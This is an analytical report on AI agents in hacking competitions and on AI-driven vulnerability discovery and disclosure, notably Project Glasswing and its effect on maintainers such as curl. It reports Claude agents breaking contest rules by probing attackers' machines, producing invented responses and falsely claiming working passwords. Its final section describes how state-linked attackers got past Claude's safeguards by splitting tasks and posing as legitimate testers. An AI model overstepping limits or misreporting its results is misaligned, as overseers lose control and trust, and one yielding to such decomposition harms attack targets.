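Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark did not separate people from AI. Teams could register accounts for agents, and 54 did. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had agent accounts.

The agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags. That is probably a minimum for AI's contribution, since players could have used AI and submitted the flags from their own accounts. Half of the 93 agent accounts were never active, so a team with an agent account did not necessarily use it.

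The typical solution came 26.1 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026. The number of teams that solved every task rose from two to 15. ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* quotes Hack The Box's warning that the results do not show AI caused teams to do better. The tasks and the players had also changed, and teams had become more familiar with the platform. The best teams may have adopted agents because they were already good at hacking and tend to try new tools early.

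### When every team could solve everything

By early 2026, agents could solve almost every task in some easier contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes BSidesSF, a San Francisco puzzle contest of easy to medium difficulty. In 2025 only the winning team came close to solving every task. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and the top ten had automated the whole process.

One competitor, playing alone, came 5th in 2025 and estimated that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. In 2026 the competitor used Claude Opus 4.6 on a $100-a-month subscription. A one-line instruction to solve the task was enough for nearly every task, with an occasional suggestion from the competitor, but this was still too slow to reach the top ten.

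The organisers ranked tied teams by speed. The leading teams had programs that watched for new tasks, started several agents on each one and submitted any flag the agents found. Shapira reports that Veria Labs solved all 52 tasks and finished first of 688 teams. It ran several models in parallel because small models finished easy tasks sooner and larger ones reasoned better about hard tasks. Another model passed useful discoveries between them.

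The BSidesSF contest was almost the reverse of Claude's experience in Airbnb's contest. The leading teams at BSidesSF could solve every task, so they differed only in speed. A human team without AI could have matched their score and still finished below them. But skilled people had built the winning systems and rival teams had similar tools, so the contest doesn't show that AI working alone beat skilled people with good tools.

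Such tasks may be easier for agents because many resemble older ones with published solutions. CTFusion, an experiment that Shapira summarises, tested three models in five live contests. The models solved an average of 6.3% of the new tasks, compared with 14.4% of a public collection of old ones. With web access for the old tasks, one agent's success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and its logs included 63 cases of copying a flag directly from the internet. A new contest is therefore a better test than a collection of old tasks, even if some of its ideas are familiar.

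Another 2026 experiment that Shapira describes suggests that agents fail on new tasks mostly because they don't recognise the kind of flaw involved. The best agents solved 19 of 30 new website-hacking tasks. Their attack planner identified the right kind of flaw in 23 tasks, and only four of those attempts failed later. None of the tested agents recognised the kinds of flaw in the other seven tasks. Faster execution would have helped with at most four of the 11 failures.

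Contest organisers have reacted in different ways. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans language models altogether, partly because beginners lose motivation when their peers use a chatbot to solve the task at once. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, the security company OtterSec offered $100,000 for formats that could remain competitive, complaining that a new model can immediately solve a task that took months to design. While playing in another contest, sylvie, who led task design for RITSEC's 2026 contest, had found that many people thought it was impossible to place well without AI.

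Another approach is to bring players into one room and use tasks designed to be hard for language models. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (uzyn, 2026) describes a six-hour final in April with 50 people and five tasks. The organisers had worked to make the tasks hard for Claude Opus and Claude Mythos in particular.

### Defending a network against people

The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition tests a different kind of work. Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense* explains that teams of eight students defend a company network against professional attackers while keeping its websites, mail and other services running. They also do business tasks, such as setting up a new service or writing a security policy. The competition has no fixed list of problems to finish, and a team can lose ground at any time.

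Claude placed 10th of 28 in the February 2025 qualifier, but this is weak evidence of how it compares with human teams, because the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the students. It placed sixth of nine in the tougher regional in March, where the students also had to protect physical devices such as security cameras and Claude did not.

Some of Claude's failures were ones a student would not have had. One server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters. The animation filled Claude's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The system then passed a summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the goal of logging in. Claude tried repeatedly but never logged in to that server. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) quotes Lucas's explanation that a person could have stopped the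 animation with a keyboard command.

Anthropic returned to the western regional in March 2026, when two of its research fellows entered 30 to 40 Claude agents, which came fifth of nine teams. qweary, one of the attackers, describes the event in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026). Each of the eight student teams received $100 of Claude use, so the event was a fairly good comparison between AI working largely alone and people who could use AI. The agents signed a message as Claude Opus, without a version number.

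The agents kept fewer services running than most student teams did and lost more points to attackers. On business tasks, the agents produced many more responses. qweary believed that they completed more than all the student teams together, but the judges found over half of the agents' responses nonsensical, invented or incomplete. qweary's comparison may be exaggerated, because every team received the same tasks. For it to be true, the students must have answered very few of them, or the agents must have answered some more than once. Still, the judges' decisions show that writing quickly was of limited use without better checking.

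The attackers also exploited the agents' trust by sending a message suggesting that some of the agents' own files and services were not what they seemed. After another attacker shut down the team's router, the agents began restoring their services but then switched some off again, apparently because of the message. They eventually corrected the mistake but lost a lot of time. The agents also broke the rules by probing the attackers' computers, and the organisers had to intervene.

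qweary could see the effects on the network but not the agents' reasoning, and had also built a rival system of agents for the attackers, so this explanation may be wrong. But a live opponent can look for a defender's weaknesses and use them repeatedly, which a puzzle cannot do. Acting quickly made the mistake worse, since the agents were dismantling services that people had not attacked.

The national event in April 2026 brought together ten student teams that had won regional contests. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team had up to 32 Claude agents and little help from staff. It came 7th of 11 over two days, although it had up to four agents for every student on a rival team. The article doesn't name the version of Claude, so the result may not show what Anthropic's best model could do at the time.

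The ranking also depended partly on the attackers. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (qweary, 2026) reports that each defending team had its own group of two to four attackers. The two attackers assigned to the Claude agents relied heavily on Claude Code themselves. A team facing a more effective group could have finished lower without defending any worse.

qweary's group attacked the student team that finished one place above the agents. These students found a hidden malicious program that the attackers had planted on every network, and removed it in time. When the attackers activated it, services failed across almost every other team. The students gained from finding the program before it acted, which mattered more than how quickly a team could respond afterwards.

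### Agents on the attacking side

AI seems to have helped the attackers more than the defenders. The Star reports that one attacker, David Cowen, went to lunch while his agents kept working. One agent found that the defenders had installed new software, got in using the software's default password, and shared the password with the other agents. The agent's speed was valuable here because the defenders might soon have closed this opening.

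The agents also made strange mistakes. Dan Borges, another attacker, had an agent that installed malware on his own computer to study it. Cowen and Evan Anderson, who worked together, gave their agents narrow jobs and watched for serious errors. An attacker can tolerate this kind of unreliability better than a defender can, since a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm and one success may be enough.

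qweary reported more than 30 successful findings on the first day of the 2026 regional, compared with five to ten in earlier events. At the same event, four of the eight student attackers used qweary's system and four did not. qweary thought that the users achieved far more, but gave no scores for the two groups and was judging a tool of their own making. The students were also not assigned at random. Some who used the system had trouble when it refused instructions or lost track of what it was doing, and went back to simpler methods.

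### An autonomous entrant in Seoul

Codegate, a major hacking contest in South Korea, included an autonomous agent in its final on 23 and 24 July 2026. The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) says that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and the Codegate Security Forum built the agent. It competed as a special guest against experienced human teams, which had qualified from a field of more than 3,300 people from 88 countries.

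The agent came 18th in the general division, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). The article presents this as evidence that AI had not yet surpassed human strategy and judgement on complex problems. The Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won.

The 18th place shows that an autonomous agent could enter a leading contest more than a year after Claude's early attempts and still lose clearly to the best people. But it is a poor guide to what AI could do in July 2026, because The Korea Times describes the agent but not the model behind it, and the BSidesSF results show how much the choice of models and the surrounding system can matter. The rank also doesn't show whether the agent was a few points behind the winners or had solved hardly anything.

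### DEF CON in 2026

The organisers of the 2026 DEF CON contest restricted and penalised solutions by AI alone in the May qualifier but allowed unlimited use of AI in the August final, according to *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*. The qualifier was a weekend puzzle contest, and 686 teams entered.

One of them, a Brazilian team of about 73 people, declared that humans led its use of AI. It solved 20 tasks and came 28th. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), written by members of the team, describes two of the tasks in enough detail to show what people and agents each contributed.

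The first task was a set of photographs of paper strips printed with network data that pigeons had supposedly carried. The data included a record of an administrator's visit to a website, but the strip with the administrator's login code was missing. Many team members spent the night copying the strips by hand.

Henrique Marcomini then realised that the printed checksum could help narrow down the missing login code. Each packet of network data carries a checksum, a number calculated from the packet's entire contents so that the receiver can detect errors. The code had eight characters with 16 possible values each, or about 4.3 billion combinations, and only a small share of them could produce the printed checksum.

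The calculation also needed the exact time the website had replied, which was missing too. Two attempts used the wrong time and failed. Another member asked an AI agent to work out the time from other packets, which it did correctly. This left 34,800 possible codes. At 50 a second, a computer could test them all in about 12 minutes, while testing all 4.3 billion would take 2.7 years. Marcomini's idea made a fast search practical, but the search would have failed without the time the agent worked out.

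In the second task, the team had a radio recording that supposedly came from a classroom voting device. An agent found that the tones fitted a pattern of 32 possible values fairly well. When the people ran out of ideas, they had agents try many ways of turning those values into text, but none worked. Another team later explained that there were closer to 256 possible values, each standing directly for a character, so the agents had been searching quickly through possibilities that did not include the answer. The Brazilian team thought the task was misleading because the recording lacked information that a real voting system would need.

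The final took place from 7 to 9 August, with twelve teams. 서울신문's *SK쉴더스 EQST, 글로벌 AI 보안 역량 입증…데프콘34 AI CTF서 글로벌 5위* (2026) describes it as a mix of an attack-and-defence contest and tasks in which teams competed for the lead. Georgia Tech reports about 16.5 hours of official play over the three days, though teams could keep working at night. Blue Water won with 578,103 points, 27% more than the second-placed team.

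The tasks included a programming language made of bird emojis, a computer with a made-up design, and a 1994 web browser that teams had to defend. Unfamiliar material like this should be harder for language models. Experienced players told Include Security that models had trouble with poorly documented software, and that hard contests still included tasks AI could not easily solve. At the DEF CON final a year earlier, AI had helped substantially with only two tasks.

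Every finalist could use AI in 2026, so the final did not pit people against AI. Blue Water's victory shows that it had the best combination of people and tools, but the scores can't show how much of the work AI did. Blue Water drew its players from six established teams, including Codegate's winner, BunkyoWesterns. A good test of people against AI would have included an autonomous team under the same rules, as in 2016, and perhaps a human team without language models.

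A mixed team of people and AI agents also won another contest at the convention, on cars and their electronics. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a vehicle-security company, announced that its researchers had finished first of 83 teams and solved every task in 25 of the 50 hours available. Several agents looked for flaws at the same time, while people reviewed the results and chose what to do next. The announcement promotes the company's own approach and does not compare the result with how the same people would perform without agents.

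That summer, AI systems also competed on real networks. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won a three-month HackerOne contest to find flaws in networks belonging to banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Tenzai used models from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. An agent's ability to work day and night matters much more over three months than in a weekend contest. But other entrants could also use AI, so Tenzai's win doesn't show how its system would have compared with skilled people working without AI.

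## What happened when the systems left the contests

In both DARPA contests, a system's job was finished once the referee accepted its proof or patch. But a flaw in real software stays dangerous until the people who run the program install a corrected version, and a machine that finds flaws quickly handles only some of the steps before that.

### From discovery to installation

The process starts when someone discovers a suspected flaw. The finder or another expert confirms that it is real and judges how serious it is. The finder then privately tells the program's maintainers, who write a patch, test it and release it in a new version. Everyone who uses the program then has to install that version. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, by convention, finders keep the details secret for 90 days to allow time for this, or for about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.

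In the invented example below, AI cuts the time for discovery from 30 days to one hour and changes nothing else.

| Step | Slow discovery | Fast discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 30 days | 1 hour |
| Confirmation and disclosure | 10 days | 10 days |
| Patch | 15 days | 15 days |
| Release | 10 days | 10 days |
| Installation | 25 days | 25 days |
| Total | 90 days | about 60 days |

Discovery now takes one hour instead of 720, but the total time has fallen by only a third. Speeding up discovery further could save at most one more hour.

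An attacker can skip most of these steps and needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit. Suppose writing the exploit takes ten days, and the attacker and the defenders start on the same day. With slow discovery, the attacker is ready on day 40 and users are exposed for 50 days, until they install the patch on day 90. If AI cuts discovery and exploit writing to an hour each, users are exposed for about 60 days. The exposure grows because AI saves the attacker about 40 days and the defenders only about 30.

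But defenders can search first. If they start 60 days before attackers get the same tool, the users in this example will have installed the patch before any attacker finds the flaw. The makers of a commercial program also have its source code, while attackers usually have only the compiled version. These advantages are smaller for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. An attacker also needs only one flaw that the defenders missed or have not finished fixing.

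### Mayhem and Cyberdyne after 2016

ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a commercial software-testing product, and in 2020 it announced a $45 million contract with the US Defense Department. A customer that tests its own code before release avoids the slowest steps, because it doesn't have to report a flaw to anyone else and no user has installed the flawed version yet.

In August 2016, the month of the machine final, Trail of Bits used its Cyber Grand Challenge system, Cyberdyne, to audit zlib, a compression library found on almost every device connected to the internet. The client was a Mozilla fund for securing open-source software. Goodman and Dinaburg, who worked at Trail of Bits, believe this was the first paid security audit by an automated system, and say it cost thousands of dollars less than a human one.

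Cyberdyne found no memory errors in the zlib functions it tested. Goodman and Dinaburg had expected this, since many people had already examined zlib, and concluded that the tested code was very unlikely to contain such errors. Their conclusion was too optimistic for some parts of the library. Cyberdyne's inputs ran 98% of the lines in one decompression file, but only 44% of those in the main compression file and none in a file that the test setup never called. The audited version contained a flaw in the compression code that could corrupt memory, which researchers found later.

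The search was automatic, but engineers had to prepare the library by hand. They adapted it to run on DECREE and wrote small programs called drivers to feed input to its functions. A driver does the same job as a harness in AIxCC, and writing a good one requires knowing how people use the library. zlib needed several because it offers compression, decompression, file handling and checksums through separate functions. This work slows down a first audit much more than later ones, since engineers can reuse the drivers when the code changes.

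### The AIxCC systems after August 2025

After the final, DARPA and its partner agency for health research set aside another $1.4 million for teams that got their systems into use on real critical software. The finalists also agreed to publish their code. Zhang and colleagues report that all seven systems, the challenges and the organisers' infrastructure are becoming open source.

The published systems aren't easy to use outside the contest. The teams built them for the contest's cloud computers, with an organiser's server to send the tasks and $135,000 to spend in a week. A volunteer who maintains a small library has no such server or budget. OSS-CRS, a follow-up project involving members of Team Atlanta, aims to let people run these systems on their own computers and combine parts of different ones.

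Maintainers didn't necessarily want everything the systems found. Under Apache POI's existing policy, for example, the crashes from the AIxCC final didn't count as security problems. A much larger number of AI findings soon showed how often maintainers disagree with such reports.

### How many flaws Project Glasswing reported and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. The project let about 50 organisations search their own software for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and public totals exist only for these scans. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the numbers of reports and patches as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives them as of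 2 November.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patched ones by about three. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws still unpatched in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers will decide that some flaws don't need fixing and Anthropic may miss patches that nobody announces. But the reporting rate is an underestimate, because the November total leaves out many earlier reports that turned out to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

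Many findings had not reached a maintainer. By November, six outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after such a check. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because nobody had time to report them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

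In its May update, Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That is much less than the 60 days in the invented example, but the average covers only one step and presumably only the flaws already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. The other 455 could not raise the average until somebody fixed them. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

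### The dispute over the count

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, gives a much lower number of fixes. Garrity counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while suspected flaws had risen by almost 12,000.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that both counts came from Anthropic. The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", while the 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a fix since receiving the report, whether or not they replied. The larger number is the better measure of how much maintainers have repaired, but even on that count, seven out of eight reported flaws remained open.

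Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws. This makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had reported only about 13% of those flaws to them. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the debate.

The two sides also disagree about accuracy. Anthropic's rate of 94.2% true findings applies only to the findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total. It counts a real bug as correct even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't plan to fix it. The rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the model can recognise a bug, but a poor measure of how useful its reports are to maintainers. The model also overrated the severity of its findings. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical, and judged that 91% were real but only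 62% were that serious.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic's ledger answers part of this complaint. It contains a code for each finding, computed from the full details, so when Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed them. The codes don't let outsiders judge the findings that are still secret.

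### Faster repairs when the finder owns the code

Organisations that searched their own software fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them in a single version. According to etn.se's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox flaws in April 2026, compared with a record of 31 the year before. Mozilla's paid engineers knew the code and did not need to wait for an outside report.

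Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic says they were faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. It doesn't say how serious these flaws were, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that organisations can also shorten the later steps if they have the staff and control the code.

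Checking reports more carefully before sending them may also help. KIberblick, which runs its own AI-assisted search, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported, compared with 12% for Anthropic. It attributes the higher rate to confirming each flaw and including proof. Both averaged about eight reports per project, so volume doesn't obviously explain the difference. But KIberblick chose only 15 projects, which may have been unusually responsive, and it is reporting on its own work.

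### What the reports meant for curl

The file-transfer tool curl is a well-run project that many people had already searched for flaws. On 6 May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received an AI report containing five flaws that Mythos had labelled as confirmed. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？*, three of the other four were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The team planned to publish the accepted flaw with a new version in late June. Even this small batch of findings would therefore take about seven weeks to reach users, partly because curl was waiting for its next release.

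By late August, Mythos could find nothing more in curl. The security company AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, which led to six entries in the public catalogue of software flaws (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). This is the company's own account, but it is what one would expect if different systems miss different flaws. It also means that defenders who search first can't assume they have found everything an attacker will.

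At the end of October the project signed up for OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends maintainers AI findings without any human check. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the first email, which arrived on 5 November and contained 45 supposed security flaws. The curl team reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
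| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change suggested in the last report would have replaced correct code with code that contained the flaw the report described. A project that installed AI patches automatically could have made its software less safe by applying it.

Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as security flaws far too readily. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, so it might have accepted more of the reports a few months earlier. Most of the bugs were theoretical problems that no user had ever reported. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems but had not yet begun to analyse another 23 ordinary bugs that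 came with them.

That is quick work for a small team, but it took up a lot of the maintainers' time for five minor security flaws. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later findings were just as trivial. He argued in *ignore the slop* that ignoring AI reports altogether would not be safe, because they are typically accurate and some describe real security flaws.

Anthropic's own test of an early version of the scanner gave a much better result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 findings from 48 projects. They judged that 85 findings met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known, and one was invalid. The two results are compatible because the testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, while all but one of curl's were rated low.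 Several AI systems had also removed hundreds of bugs from curl beforehand, leaving fewer serious ones to find.

### When everyone runs the same search

Other maintainers also found the AI reports useful but struggled with how many there were. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as those from people, and sometimes better. An attached exploit was especially helpful because an engineer could run it and confirm the flaw at once, at least for flaws that a machine can demonstrate.

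Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security team rose from about nine a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Even if each one took half as long to check as before, the team would have almost four times as much work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the private list for reporting security flaws in its kernel had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws.

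In a hacking contest, duplicate findings waste only the competitor's own money, but when a hundred people run the same model on Linux, maintainers may have to read the same report a hundred times. Duplicates also became a problem within Anthropic's own findings, rising from two in September to 1,670 in November by Garrity's count.

Maintainers who opt in to Anthropic's OSS Scanner receive reports of suspected flaws sooner but have to sort out the errors themselves. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 suspected flaws and had people review only about 6,000, so it could not validate them fast enough. Anthropic's page about the service, *OSS Scanner*, recommends it only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The projects with the fewest maintainers, which may have the most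 undiscovered flaws, are therefore the least able to use it.

Companies have begun offering more engineers as well as more AI. IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and deliver tested patches, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. Chainguard, a smaller company, committed 100 engineers and wants to take over maintenance where nobody else will.

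### After the patch exists

A patch can also get stuck before release. Many projects develop new code in a main branch while still supporting older versions that customers use, and someone has to copy each security fix into those versions. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) presents Nisimi's search for fixes that had reached the main branch but were missing from released versions. Finding these gaps used to be very hard and is now easy. An attacker can do the same search, and the existing fix shows exactly where the flaw is.

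Installing patches takes even longer at many large companies. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget that Fortune 500 companies need more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. This is an estimate by a manager whose company sells help with the problem, but even half that time would be much longer than an attacker now needs. Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

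An attacker who waits for a patch doesn't have to discover the flaw independently, because comparing the old and new versions of the program shows what the maintainers changed and helps the attacker work out why. Releasing a patch protects the people who install it quickly and increases the danger to everyone else. Anthropic notes on its research site that a large share of real harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Its count of 629 patched flaws doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

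So far, attackers are known to have exploited few of the flaws Anthropic found. Garrity traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. This count is good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it leaves out unnoticed attacks and flaws that attackers found with their own AI. It also doesn't measure how many attacks the patches prevented.

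Defenders had a fairly short head start. On 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Less than three weeks before the release, maintainers had patched only 97 of the reported open-source flaws. The safeguards may extend the head start, but only until attackers get around them or another developer releases an equally capable model without them.

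### An intrusion carried out mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. They got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be testing security for a legitimate company.

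Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. The AI explored networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. At its busiest, it made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match by hand. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in.

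These decisions may not have slowed the attackers much, because everyone involved worked for the same operation and one person could approve the next stage within minutes. A defender who finds a flaw in someone else's program may have to wait weeks for the maintainers to fix it, and then for thousands of users who have never heard of the flaw to install the fix.

Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. With about 30 targets, they could tolerate many such failures. Anthropic published few technical details for outsiders to check its account, and had no comparison with a skilled human group attacking the same organisations. The campaign therefore shows that AI could do most of the work of a real intrusion at high speed in 2025, but not that it broke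 into more organisations than experienced hackers with ordinary tools would have.
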